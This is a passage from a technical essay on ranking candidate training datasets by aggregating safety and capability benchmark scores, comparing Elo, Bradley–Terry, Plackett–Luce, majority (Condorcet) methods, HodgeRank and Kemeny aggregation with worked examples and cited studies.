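The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, estimates similar strengths one result at a time. If A has rating *R_A* and B has rating *R_B*, the expected result for A is

*E_A* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After the comparison, A's rating changes to

*R_A* + *K*(*S_A* − *E_A*)

where *S_A* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the step. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The difference *S_A* − *E_A* is also the slope of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood for that one result, so each update is a small step towards a better fit. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, describe the procedure as online gradient descent.

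Each update depends on the current ratings, so the same results in a different order can give different final ratings. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and *K* = 32, a common value for chess novices. If the developer enters the four capability benchmarks first, A builds a lead of 112 points. Its three safety losses then count as upsets, so each takes more points from A than any of its wins added, and B finishes 4 points ahead. If the developer enters the safety benchmarks first, A finishes 52 points ahead.

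Boubdir, Kim and colleagues measured this effect in *Elo Uncovered* (2023) by simulating 1,000 comparisons between two language models and reshuffling them. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. When the two were nearly equal, a single ordering often put the wrong model ahead, especially with a large *K*. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ratings more stable.

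Elo gives recent results more weight, which suits a chess player whose skill changes. The columns of a score table have no time order, and the developer has all the results at once, so there is no reason to prefer Elo to the full Bradley–Terry fit.

### What the model adds

The Bradley–Terry model can handle missing comparisons. Its fitted strengths account for how strong each candidate's rivals were, whereas a plain win rate overrates a candidate that mostly faced weak ones. This helps when a developer has built up a table of results over several months without running older candidates on newer benchmarks.

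However, the correction works only if the missing scores are unrelated to how well a candidate would have done. Suppose the developer ran C on the three safety benchmarks but not on the four capability benchmarks. The results would be 4–3 for A against B, 3–0 for C against A and 2–1 for B against C. Fitting these gives log-strengths of 0.58 for C, 0 for B and −0.24 for A. C moves from last place to first because the missing benchmarks are the ones where it does worst, and the model cannot correct for that.

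The Bradley–Terry model also provides a measure of uncertainty. The usual large-sample formula gives B's lead of 0.20 over A a standard error of 0.64. A 95% interval for B's chance of beating A therefore runs from about 26% to 81%, and seven benchmarks are far too few to separate the two. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) offers another way to obtain such intervals, which Grishina and colleagues adopted. This method starts from a bell-shaped distribution of plausible log-strengths, which also keeps the estimates finite when a candidate is unbeaten.

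The model can also include covariates, or known features of each comparison. Grishina and colleagues let the strengths of their algorithms vary with properties of the test data, such as its sparsity, so they could predict a ranking for new data without running every algorithm. A developer could similarly let strengths differ between safety and capability benchmarks. In the invented table, A would then rank first on capability and last on safety. Separate strengths describe the scores better than a single strength does, but they produce two rankings, and the developer still has to choose between safety and capability.

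The Bradley–Terry model did only slightly better than averaging in their experiment. The researchers took every set of three algorithms on every test dataset and checked whether the overall ranking put them in the same order as the results on that dataset. The Bradley–Terry ranking matched in 51.0% of cases and the ranking by mean score in 48.8%. This measure uses only order, so it favours the Bradley–Terry model, which also uses only order.

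### What the model assumes

The central assumption of the Bradley–Terry model is that a single strength explains a candidate's results against every rival, so the odds must multiply. If A beats B at odds of 4 to 3 and B beats C at 6 to 1, A should beat C at 8 to 1. In the invented table, A beat C at only 4 to 3. A has one level of performance for capability and another for safety, and a single number cannot represent both. The model gives B a 55% chance of beating A, which describes neither kind of benchmark, since A won every capability comparison and B won every safety one.

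Real data often violate the assumption too. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, ranging from chess and tennis results to human votes on 129 language models. For most of the datasets, they fitted strengths on half of the data and checked whether adding those strengths improved predictions on the rest, which it would not do if the Bradley–Terry model were true. The tests rejected the model on all eight datasets, with a p-value of 0.001 for the language models.

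Even so, Elo often predicted results better than more flexible methods, particularly where most players had met few of the others. On the language-model votes, it had almost the same prediction error as a method that recorded a separate win rate for each pair (0.661 against 0.662). When data is scarce, a simple model can predict better than a flexible one even if its assumptions are slightly wrong. This advantage grows with the number of candidates, because the Bradley–Terry model needs *n* − 1 numbers while separate win rates need *n*(*n* − 1)/2. With three datasets, the model needs two numbers instead of three, so a developer gains almost nothing by replacing the actual win rates with fitted ones.

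The other assumption is that comparisons are independent, which fails in two ways here. When a benchmark ranks B above C and C above A, it must also rank B above A, so its three comparisons contain less information than three separate matches. The four capability benchmarks also agree completely, and may largely measure the same thing. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard error as a result.

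The Plackett–Luce model avoids the first problem by treating each benchmark's whole ranking as one observation. It fills the places from the top, with each remaining candidate's chance proportional to its strength:

P(*i*, then *j*, then *k*) = [*s_i* / (*s_i* + *s_j* + *s_k*)] × [*s_j* / (*s_j* + *s_k*)]

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the invented table gives log-strengths of 0 for B, −0.41 for A and −1.02 for C. B's chance against A rises to 60%, because under this model A's three last places count heavily against it. The model still treats benchmarks as independent.

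### Comparing question by question

A developer can also treat each test question, rather than each benchmark, as a comparison. A candidate that answers correctly beats one that does not, and two candidates with the same result tie. This gives thousands of comparisons instead of seven and has a sound statistical basis. Hamilton and colleagues show that if the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty, then wins on the questions that exactly one of two candidates gets right follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the difficulty cancels out.

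But if ties count as half-wins, this method ranks candidates the same way averaging does. Suppose *r* of *n* candidates answer a question correctly. Each of them beats *n* − *r* rivals and ties with *r* − 1, earning (*n* − *r*) + (*r* − 1)/2 points. Each of the others ties with *n* − *r* − 1 rivals, earning (*n* − *r* − 1)/2 points. The difference is *n*/2 for every question, whatever the value of *r*, so the method ranks candidates by their total number of correct answers.

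Large benchmarks therefore count for more than small ones. If all seven benchmarks in the invented table had 300 questions, the ranking would match the raw averages and C would win. If the knowledge exam had 10,000 questions and the others still had 300 each, A's three-point lead over C on that exam would be worth 300 correct answers, while C's 40-point lead on jailbreak resistance would be worth 120. Across all seven benchmarks, A would get 153 more correct answers than C and 128 more than B. Counting by benchmark selects B, so the unit of comparison alone can change which dataset the developer keeps. To limit the effect of benchmark size, the developer could give each benchmark the same total weight.

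Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, combined results from different leaderboards, where many models have no score on many tests. They ranked the models on each question, fitted a Plackett–Luce model to those rankings, and used Kendall's τ to compare the resulting ranking with each leaderboard's ranking by mean score. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The leaderboards were HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover language models, and VHELM and LMMs-Eval, which cover models that also interpret images.

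| Leaderboard | Plackett–Luce | Bradley–Terry, as on LMArena | Elo | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| VHELM | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| LMMs-Eval | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The Plackett–Luce ranking remained nearly as accurate when the researchers removed up to 95% of the results, which suggests that evaluators could run as few as one-twentieth of the evaluations. That would help a developer with many candidate datasets. However, the experiment ranked models rather than datasets, and the results were removed at random.

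The table's figures measure only how closely each method matches the mean-score ranking, which Ghosh and colleagues used as the correct answer because nothing better was available. Close agreement is unsurprising for questions with right and wrong answers, where counting wins is nearly the same as counting correct answers. The Borda count's poor results on the last two leaderboards may come partly from missing data, since a model given fewer tests had fewer chances to earn points.

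The researchers acknowledge that the Plackett–Luce model can contradict a consistent set of pairwise majority results. In the invented table, most benchmarks rank A above B, most rank B above C, and most rank A above C, yet the model ranks B first.

### Minorities of benchmarks

Pairwise counts also discard information about which benchmarks agree with one another. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in the reverse order. A second population has ten equal groups with varied tastes, but every pair of models gets the same share of votes as in the first. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the models from *a* to *f* for both populations. Everyone in the second population has their favourite among the top three, while 40% of users in the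 first rank those three last.

To detect such cases, the researchers adapt local stability, a test that Aziz and colleagues proposed in 2017 for elected committees. A shortlist of *k* candidates passes if, for every candidate left out, no more than 1/*k* of the voters prefer it to everything on the list. They applied the test to a simulated population based on LMArena votes, with 20 models and one group of users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within each group had very similar tastes, the top four and top five of the Bradley–Terry ranking failed. With more variation, only the top five failed, and with a great deal of variation, every shortlist passed. The researchers' own ranking methods passed in all cases. The real votes do not include complete rankings from each user, so the simulation shows that failures are plausible on LMArena but not how often they happen.

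In a score table, a cohesive minority might be a handful of safety tests among dozens of capability tests. Local stability gives such a minority limited protection. When the developer keeps only one dataset, *k* is 1 and every choice passes. For a shortlist of two, the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model both select B and A. This shortlist also passes, because only the jailbreak benchmark ranks C above both, and it has one-seventh of the vote when the limit is one-half. If 5 of 50 benchmarks measured jailbreak resistance and all ranked the same excluded dataset above every dataset on the shortlist, the shortlist would fail only if it contained more than ten datasets.

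## When majority verdicts form a cycle

The Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model both rank B first in the invented table, although four of the seven benchmarks rank A above B. A developer can avoid this by comparing datasets in pairs and deciding each comparison by majority. One dataset beats another if more benchmarks rank it above the other than below, and these verdicts form the majority relation. A dataset that beats every rival is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed majority voting in 1785.

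In the invented table, A is the Condorcet winner even though it scores lowest on all three safety benchmarks, because capability has four votes and safety has three.

The majority verdict between two datasets depends only on their own scores, so adding or dropping a third dataset cannot change it. With an even number of benchmarks, two datasets can tie. Gordienko and colleagues allow for this by defining a weak Condorcet winner as a dataset that matches or beats each rival on at least half of the benchmarks.

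### A cycle among the three datasets

Majority verdicts do not always produce a ranking. Suppose A scores 65 instead of 50 on jailbreak resistance, and the developer gives one vote each to capability, request handling (harmful-request refusal and benign-request compliance) and jailbreak resistance.

| Vote | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A (73) | B (71) | C (70) |
| Request handling | B (80) | C (79) | A (70) |
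| Jailbreak resistance | C (90) | A (65) | B (60) |

A beats B on capability and jailbreak resistance, B beats C on capability and request handling, and C beats A on request handling and jailbreak resistance. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so whichever dataset the developer keeps, two of the three benchmarks rank the same alternative above it. The Borda count doesn't pick a winner either, because it gives each dataset three points. Condorcet described this paradox, and Arrow's impossibility theorem later extended the problem to a much wider class of aggregation rules.

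Neither change causes the cycle by itself. If A's jailbreak score stays at 50 and there are three votes, B beats both A and C. If the score rises to 65 but each of the seven benchmarks counts as a separate vote, A beats B five to two and C four to three.

A developer who compares each new dataset only with the current favourite might never notice the cycle, and will always end up choosing whichever dataset arrives last. If A and B come first, A beats B and then loses to C. If B and C come first, B beats C and then loses to A. If A and C come first, C beats A and then loses to B.

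### How often cycles occur

*Beyond Arrow* looked for cycles among language models in HELM's MMLU results. The models were the candidates, and the voters were measures of performance on the same exam subject, such as accuracy, response time and answer length. On formal logic, a GPT-4 model beat a Qwen1.5 model on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

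The researchers found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, they counted a subject if even one combination of three measures and three models produced a cycle, and they searched every such combination of six measures and all models with complete results, up to about 30,000 per subject.

Another of their experiments gives a better idea of how often majority verdicts fail to produce a consistent ranking. They tested every combination of 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of three to six measures on every subject. The majority relation gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings with the same numbers of models and measures.

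That figure is probably too optimistic for benchmarks that conflict. Four of the six measures were versions of accuracy that differed only in how closely an answer had to match the correct one, so any two of them could usually outvote a measure of another kind. The majority ranking was consistent in 99.94% of cases with two accuracy measures and one efficiency measure, but in 80.84% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures.

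Having more candidates also makes cycles more likely. Three votes can rank three candidates in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) form a cycle. With nine candidates and three votes, about 86% of random combinations fail to give a consistent ranking. The figure for the HELM models was 20%.

The researchers ran similar tests on PMLB and OpenML, two collections of datasets for testing classification algorithms. In these tests, the algorithms were the candidates and each dataset was a separate case.

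| Collection and voters | Cases | Consistent majority ranking | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU: accuracy, response time, answer length | 4,731 | 3,825 (81%) | 3,965 (84%) |
| PMLB: accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 63 | 51 (81%) | 60 (95%) |
| OpenML: accuracy, training time, test time | 80 | 40 (50%) | 61 (76%) |

The last column matters more to a developer who will keep only one dataset, because a cycle among the lower places does not change which dataset wins. On OpenML, 21 cases had a clear winner but no consistent ranking of the rest.

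Some comparisons contain no cycles. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compared four models on one financial task and found a clear Condorcet winner. The paper suggests that cycles are more likely with larger, more varied sets of models and a wider range of tasks.

None of these counts covers training datasets or safety benchmarks. Accuracy and speed conflict roughly as capability and safety do, so the results for mixed measures are a better guide than the overall 93.65%, but still a loose one.

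### Rankings that cannot produce a cycle

With an odd number of votes and no ties, three candidates can form a cycle only if each comes first on some vote, second on another and last on another. Any larger cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer can rule out cycles by checking every set of three. *Beyond Arrow* examines three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking.

Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be ordered along a line so that each benchmark's ranking falls steadily on both sides of its top candidate. The paper's example compares three models on the MMLU subject of human aging. A newer GPT-4 model was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older GPT-4 model gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 came second on both accuracy and speed, so the rankings are single-peaked when it is placed in the middle. It beat each of the other models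 on two of the three measures, and GPT-3.5 came second overall.

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked rankings cannot produce a cycle when the number of voters is odd. When the votes are ordered by where their top candidates lie on the line, the middle vote's top candidate beats any candidate further right. This is because the middle vote and all the votes to its left rank that candidate higher, and together they make up a majority. The same argument shows that it beats any candidate further left. Removing the winner and repeating the process gives second place, then third, and so on.

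The original invented table is single-peaked on the line A–B–C because B never comes last. When all seven benchmarks vote, four rank A first, so the middle vote is a capability benchmark and A wins. When capability, request handling and jailbreak resistance have one vote each, the middle vote is request handling and B wins. Raising A's jailbreak score to 65 puts B last in the jailbreak-resistance vote. Each dataset then comes last in at least one vote, so the rankings are not single-peaked on any line.

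Rankings are group-separable if the candidates, and every smaller set of three or more of them, can be split into two groups so that each benchmark ranks one group entirely above the other. Benchmarks may disagree about which group is on top. For example, if one model is both slower and less accurate than all the others, speed and accuracy benchmarks both rank it last, so it forms one group and the remaining models form the other.

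With three candidates, group separability means that one of them never comes second. Every vote ranks that candidate above both rivals or below both, so it must beat both or lose to both, and no cycle can form. In the original invented table, A is always first or last. It beats both rivals when there are seven votes and loses to both when there are three.

The third pattern is near-consensus, where any two benchmarks disagree about the order of at most one pair (a Kendall distance of at most 1). All the benchmarks then agree about every pair except perhaps one. The two candidates in that pair are neighbours in the ranking, so the majority can put them in either order without causing a cycle. The different versions of accuracy in HELM often agree this closely.

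*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) surveys these and related patterns. One of them, value restriction, requires only that among any three candidates, at least one is never ranked first, never ranked second or never ranked last.

Safety and capability benchmarks are unlikely to meet the near-consensus condition. In the HELM results, near-consensus held on every subject for 79% of the combinations that used only accuracy measures, but for only 4% of those that included an efficiency measure. Single-peakedness held on every subject for 99% and 33% of these combinations, respectively. Of the 760 cases where a different model was best on each of accuracy, time and length, about a third met at least one of the three conditions.

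Single-peakedness is more plausible when the candidates are versions of one mixture with different shares of refusal data. For example, the mixtures in which Mou and colleagues varied only the amount of OpenOrca data fit on a line, with the best for capability at one end and the best for safety at the other. Datasets from unrelated sources may not fit on any obvious line, because one may teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests, while another protects it better against jailbreaks and a third preserves its maths.

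Majority verdicts can avoid a cycle even when none of these conditions holds. On OpenML, only four of the 80 cases met any of the conditions, yet 40 had a consistent majority ranking. With a few candidate datasets, checking the majority verdicts directly is quicker.

### Separating the consistent part from the cyclic part

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method, now known as HodgeRank, that splits the pairwise results into a consistent part and a cyclic part. The size of the cyclic part measures how far the votes are from a consistent ranking, which a yes-or-no check for cycles does not.

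Let *m*(*i*, *k*) be the number of votes for *i* over *k* minus the number for *k* over *i*. HodgeRank gives each candidate a score *r* so that the differences *r*(*i*) − *r*(*k*) match these margins as closely as possible, using least squares. When every vote ranks all *n* candidates, the solution is simple:

*r*(*i*) = sum of *i*'s margins against all rivals / *n*

The differences between the scores are the consistent part, and whatever remains of the margins is the cyclic part. With three candidates, adding the margins around the loop gives the curl, which measures the inconsistency:

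curl = *m*(A, B) + *m*(B, C) + *m*(C, A)

The consistent part sums to zero around the loop, so the cyclic part of each comparison is one-third of the curl. The next table shows the results for the original invented table and the three-vote cycle.

| Votes | Comparison | Margin | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table, seven votes | A over B | +1 | −0.67 | +1.67 |
| | B over C | +5 | +3.33 | +1.67 |
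| | C over A | −1 | −2.67 | +1.67 |
| Cycle, three votes | A over B | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| | B over C | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| | C over A | +1 | 0 | +1 |

In the three-vote example, all three datasets score zero and the margins are entirely cyclic, so the votes contain no information about which dataset is best overall.

The original table has no majority cycle, but it still has a cyclic part, which accounts for 31% of the total squared margins. The consistent part gives scores of 1.33 for B, 0.67 for A and −2 for C. These scores follow the Borda order, which Jiang and colleagues show is always the case for complete rankings. The consistent part puts B ahead of A by 0.67, but the cyclic part favours A by 1.67, so A wins the majority vote by 1. The Borda count depends only on the consistent part, while the majority relation depends on both, so they choose different datasets. A majority cycle appears only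 when the cyclic part decides every comparison in the loop. Here it is too small to reverse A's win over C.

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They argue that if it is large, there is no reason to think the consistent part is more informative than the cyclic part.

The method can also use average score differences instead of votes. In a complete table these differences have no cyclic part, and so cannot form a cycle, because A's average lead over B plus B's average lead over C equals A's average lead over C. They can form one if scores are missing and the developer compares each pair only on the benchmarks they share. If some pairs have no comparison at all, a longer loop can exist even when every trio looks consistent. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara,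 Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) notes that these hidden loops disappear when every pair has a comparison, and adds a cyclic term to the Bradley–Terry model to avoid distorting the estimated strengths.

### Noise or a real trade-off

Some cycles result from measurement error. In the three-vote example, B is only one point ahead of C on request handling. If C scored 81 instead of 79, it would beat the other two and the cycle would disappear.

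*Beyond Arrow* measures this fragility with a buffer, the smallest score gap among the votes that support the majority verdicts in the cycle. The gaps are two and five points for A's win over B, one point on each of two votes for B's win over C, and nine and 25 points for C's win over A. The buffer is therefore one point, a difference that a second training run could easily reverse.

Random error can also make a consistent majority ranking inconsistent. The researchers drew 10,000 new samples from each subject's exam questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length. In cases where the majority ranking was originally consistent, it became inconsistent in an average of 5.6% of samples. The original winner still beat every rival in 87.1% of samples.

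Other cycles reflect real differences between the candidates, and better measurement will not remove them. Okahara and colleagues write that a common explanation is that the comparisons involve several skills or mix several orderings, each consistent by itself. The three-vote example fits because capability, request handling and jailbreak resistance each rank the datasets consistently. Similarly, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies in language models' own choices that sampling noise could not explain. Deleting genuine cycles as errors may discard valid preferences. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) gives this warning about its own method, which cleans up language models' judgments on the assumption that most cycles are random errors.

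In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) give a formal test of whether the cyclic part is larger than random error would produce. The test rejected a purely consistent ranking of teams in all nine NBA seasons they examined. It is also much more sensitive than the traditional method of counting cyclic trios. In a simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair, the test detected a built-in cyclic pattern 82% of the time, while counting trios detected it 8% of the time.

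Like the Bradley–Terry model, this test assumes that comparisons are independent, so it does not suit a score table well. A developer can instead resample the questions, repeat the training runs with different random seeds, and count how often the same cycle appears. If it appears nearly every time, the trade-off is probably real.

### The Smith set as a shortlist

When there is no Condorcet winner, the developer can still narrow the choice to the Smith set, the smallest group of datasets in which every member beats every dataset outside the group. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only member. To find the set, the developer starts with the dataset that has the most pairwise wins, adds any dataset that beats or draws with a member, and repeats this until no more qualify.

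*Beyond Arrow* recommends checking first for a consistent majority ranking, then for a Condorcet winner, and using the Smith set as the last step. In 18 of the 19 OpenML cases with no Condorcet winner, the Smith set was smaller than the full list of seven algorithms. The paper suggests choosing from the Smith set according to the purpose of the evaluation, for example by taking the most accurate model.

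In the three-vote example, the Smith set contains all three datasets, so the developer must choose by priority. The choice is A if capability comes first, B if request handling does and C if jailbreak resistance does. With the original seven votes, the Smith set contains only A, the weakest dataset on every safety benchmark. A shortlist based on majorities does not protect against a poor safety result if safety benchmarks are in the minority.

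The Smith set can also include a dominated candidate. Suppose the developer adds a dataset D to the three-vote example, and D scores one point lower than C on every benchmark. D loses to B and C but beats A on request handling and jailbreak resistance. The Smith set must then include D, because A is a member and does not beat D. The developer can prevent this by removing dominated datasets first. Another option is the uncovered set, a stricter shortlist that excludes a candidate if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. This shortlist excludes D because C beats both D and A, the only dataset that D beats.

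## Kemeny aggregation

A majority cycle can leave the developer with a shortlist that contains every dataset. Kemeny aggregation, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, always produces at least one full ranking. It considers every possible order of the datasets and keeps the one that disagrees least with the benchmarks.

The Kendall distance measures disagreement between two rankings by counting the pairs that they put in opposite order. A-B-C and B-A-C differ only on A and B, so their distance is 1. A-B-C and C-B-A differ on all three pairs, so their distance is 3. With *n* candidates, the distance cannot exceed *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If *m* benchmarks rank the candidates as *R*₁ to *R_m*, the total disagreement of a ranking *R* is

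*D*(*R*) = *d*(*R*, *R*₁) + *d*(*R*, *R*₂) + … + *d*(*R*, *R_m*)

where *d* is the Kendall distance. A Kemeny ranking is any *R* that makes *D*(*R*) as small as possible.

### Scoring all six orders

Three datasets have six possible orders. The next table gives the distance from each order to the benchmarks in the original invented table.

| Order | Four capability benchmarks | Harmful-request refusal | Benign-request compliance | Jailbreak resistance | Total |
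|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 4 × 0 = 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| B-A-C | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| B-C-A | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| A-C-B | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| C-A-B | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| C-B-A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

A-B-C has the fewest disagreements, so the developer keeps A. Its total is 7, from the three benchmarks that rank B above A, the three that rank C above A and the one that ranks C above B. The Borda order, B-A-C, has 8. It differs only in putting B above A, and four of the seven benchmarks rank A above B.

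A Condorcet winner always comes first in a Kemeny ranking. If it ranked lower, swapping it with the candidate directly above it would reduce the total disagreement with the benchmarks, because most benchmarks rank the Condorcet winner higher. Kemeny aggregation therefore offers no more protection against poor safety results than majority comparison does.

The total also doesn't reflect how unevenly the disagreements are spread across the benchmarks. A-B-C agrees perfectly with the capability benchmarks but contradicts jailbreak resistance on every pair, while B-A-C contradicts no benchmark on more than two pairs. Kemeny considered a second version of his rule that does reflect this, by minimising the sum of the squared distances. That sum is 17 for A-B-C and 10 for B-A-C, so this version selects B.

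Kemeny compared the two versions to the statistical median and mean and did not choose between them. Young and Levenglick (*A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, 1977) argue for the median because the mean can rank a Condorcet winner second. Young (*Optimal Group Decisions*, 1994) adds that the mean gives extra weight to voters with extreme rankings, so a voter's opinion of two candidates can count for more just because the voter has an unusual opinion of a third.

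In the invented table, the safety benchmarks are furthest from the majority order, and a developer may well want them to count for more. Squaring is a poor way to achieve this because it favours whichever benchmarks are in the minority. It would favour capability if the developer had run more safety benchmarks than capability ones.

### Breaking a cycle

In the three-vote example from the discussion of cycles, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each have four disagreements, and the other three orders have five. The first three tie under the rule because the votes are symmetric in A, B and C.

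Unequal weights can break the tie. Suppose the developer gives capability a weight of 3 and gives request handling and jailbreak resistance a weight of 2 each. A then beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so the cycle remains. Any ranking contradicts a total weight of at least 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, the sum of the losing sides. It must also reverse at least one of the three majority results, and each reversal adds that result's margin to the total. Reversing C's win over A adds 1, which gives A-B-C a total of 8. Reversing either of the other two adds 3, so B-C-A and C-A-B each have a total of 10. The developer keeps A because A-B-C has the lowest total.

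With three candidates, the Kemeny ranking breaks a cycle by reversing its narrowest majority. Condorcet had already found this rule, but according to Young he became confused when he tried to extend it to four or more candidates. The extension is difficult because larger cycles overlap, so reversing one majority may break several of them at once.

Computer scientists describe finding a Kemeny ranking as finding a minimum feedback arc set. They draw each candidate as a point, add an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, and label the arrow with the margin. The minimum feedback arc set is the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose removal leaves no cycles. At least one ranking agrees with all the remaining arrows, and any such ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

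### The case from axioms

Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule that satisfies three conditions.

- Neutrality means that the rule treats all candidates alike, so renaming the datasets changes only the names in the result.
- Consistency means that if two separate groups of benchmarks produce the same ranking, the combined group produces it too. If the groups have tied rankings, the combined result consists of the rankings that they share.
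- The Condorcet property means that if most benchmarks prefer A to B, no winning ranking places B directly above A. If the benchmarks split evenly, swapping A and B when they are neighbours gives another winning ranking.

The Borda count satisfies the first two conditions but fails the third, as the invented table shows. Young characterises Kemeny's rule by a different set of conditions, one of which is that removing the candidates at the top or bottom of the ranking does not reorder the rest.

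The consistency condition is less useful to a developer who wants only a winner, because it applies to whole rankings. A dataset can win in two separate groups of benchmarks and lose when the developer combines them. Suppose the first group has ten benchmarks, of which four rank the datasets A-B-C, three B-C-A and three C-A-B. The Kemeny ranking is A-B-C. In a second group of five, three benchmarks rank them A-C-B and two C-A-B, so the Kemeny ranking is A-C-B. A wins in both groups, but across all 15 benchmarks C beats both A and B by 8 to 7, so C wins.

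Young and Levenglick also proved that with three or more candidates, no rule that always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists can be consistent in its choice of winner. A developer who wants any candidate that wins on two separate groups of benchmarks to also win on the combined set therefore needs a rule without the Condorcet property, such as the Borda count.

The theorem also assumes that majorities should decide. A developer who doesn't want four similar capability tests to outvote three safety tests has little reason to accept the Condorcet property.

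### The case from probability

The second justification treats benchmarks as imperfect judges of a correct ranking. In Condorcet's model, each judge puts any given pair in the right order with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one-half. Errors on different pairs and by different judges are independent. If *M* is the total number of pairwise judgments, the probability of the observed results when *R* is the correct ranking is proportional to

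*p*^(*M* − *D*(*R*)) × (1 − *p*)^*D*(*R*)

The invented table contains 21 judgments, so the probability of the results is *p*¹⁴(1 − *p*)⁷ for A-B-C and *p*¹³(1 − *p*)⁸ for B-A-C. Since *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, the ranking with the fewest disagreements makes the results most likely. Statisticians call this ranking the maximum likelihood estimate.

Independent errors could make a single judge prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a benchmark's scores cannot do. The Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows proposed in 1957, avoids this by assigning probabilities to whole rankings:

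P(benchmark *j* produces *R_j*) = φ^*d*(*R_j*, *R*) / *Z*

Here *R* is the correct ranking, *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and φ, the dispersion, measures how noisy the benchmarks are. At φ = 0, every benchmark reproduces the correct ranking, and at φ = 1, all rankings are equally likely. Condorcet's model gives the same formula, with φ = (1 − *p*)/*p*, once it excludes inconsistent judges. Multiplying the probabilities for all benchmarks gives φ^*D*(*R*) / *Z^m*, so the Kemeny ranking is again the most likely.

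The most likely ranking does not always begin with the candidate that is most likely to be best. In the invented table, suppose all six orders are equally plausible before the developer sees the scores. Under the model, if *p* is 0.7, A has a 62% chance of being best and B has a 37% chance. If *p* is 0.55, A's chance is 40% and B's is 44%, although A-B-C is still the most likely order. B overtakes A because both B-A-C and B-C-A fit the results fairly well, whereas A-C-B fits them badly.

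Young (1988) notes in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the Borda count can sometimes give a sharper estimate of the best alternative than the Kemeny ranking does. A developer who accepts the noise model but needs only one dataset should therefore, for each dataset, add up the probabilities of all the orders that rank it first. With only a few datasets, this takes no more work than finding the Kemeny ranking.

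### Is there one correct order?

Young distinguishes two views of why voters disagree. On the "relativist" view they value different things, and on the "rationalist" view some of them are mistaken about a fact. His example of the rationalist view is a vote on whether more police, longer sentences or training for former prisoners would reduce crime most per dollar. Those policies have a correct ranking even if nobody knows it.

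Several coding benchmarks may similarly measure the same skill. If two of them disagree about whether dataset A or B produces the model that programs better, one may contain an unrepresentative set of questions. But a coding benchmark and a jailbreak benchmark measure different things, so both can be right when they disagree.

The invented table does not look like noise around one order. If A-B-C is the correct order, the Mallows model fits best when φ is about 0.57. At that value, it predicts that 38% of benchmarks differ from A-B-C on exactly one pair, because small errors are the most common, but none of the seven does. Four match A-B-C exactly, two differ on two pairs, and one differs on all three. We would expect this pattern if two groups of benchmarks measured different qualities.

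The noise model can allow some judges to be more reliable than others. Young reports that the best weight for a judge who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a judge who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. These weights depend on how accurately each judge identifies a shared correct order, so a developer who trusts all the benchmarks equally but cares more about safety can't use them to give safety more weight.

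Young also defends Kemeny's rule on the relativist view, where it serves as a fair compromise between people with different values. That defence is weaker for benchmarks, because they are not owed fair treatment. The rule is easier to justify within a family of benchmarks that measure the same quality. In the invented table, applying it to the capability benchmarks gives A-B-C with no disagreements, and applying it to the safety benchmarks gives B-C-A with one disagreement. This leaves the developer with two fairly well-supported rankings to choose between on other grounds.

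### Computing the ranking

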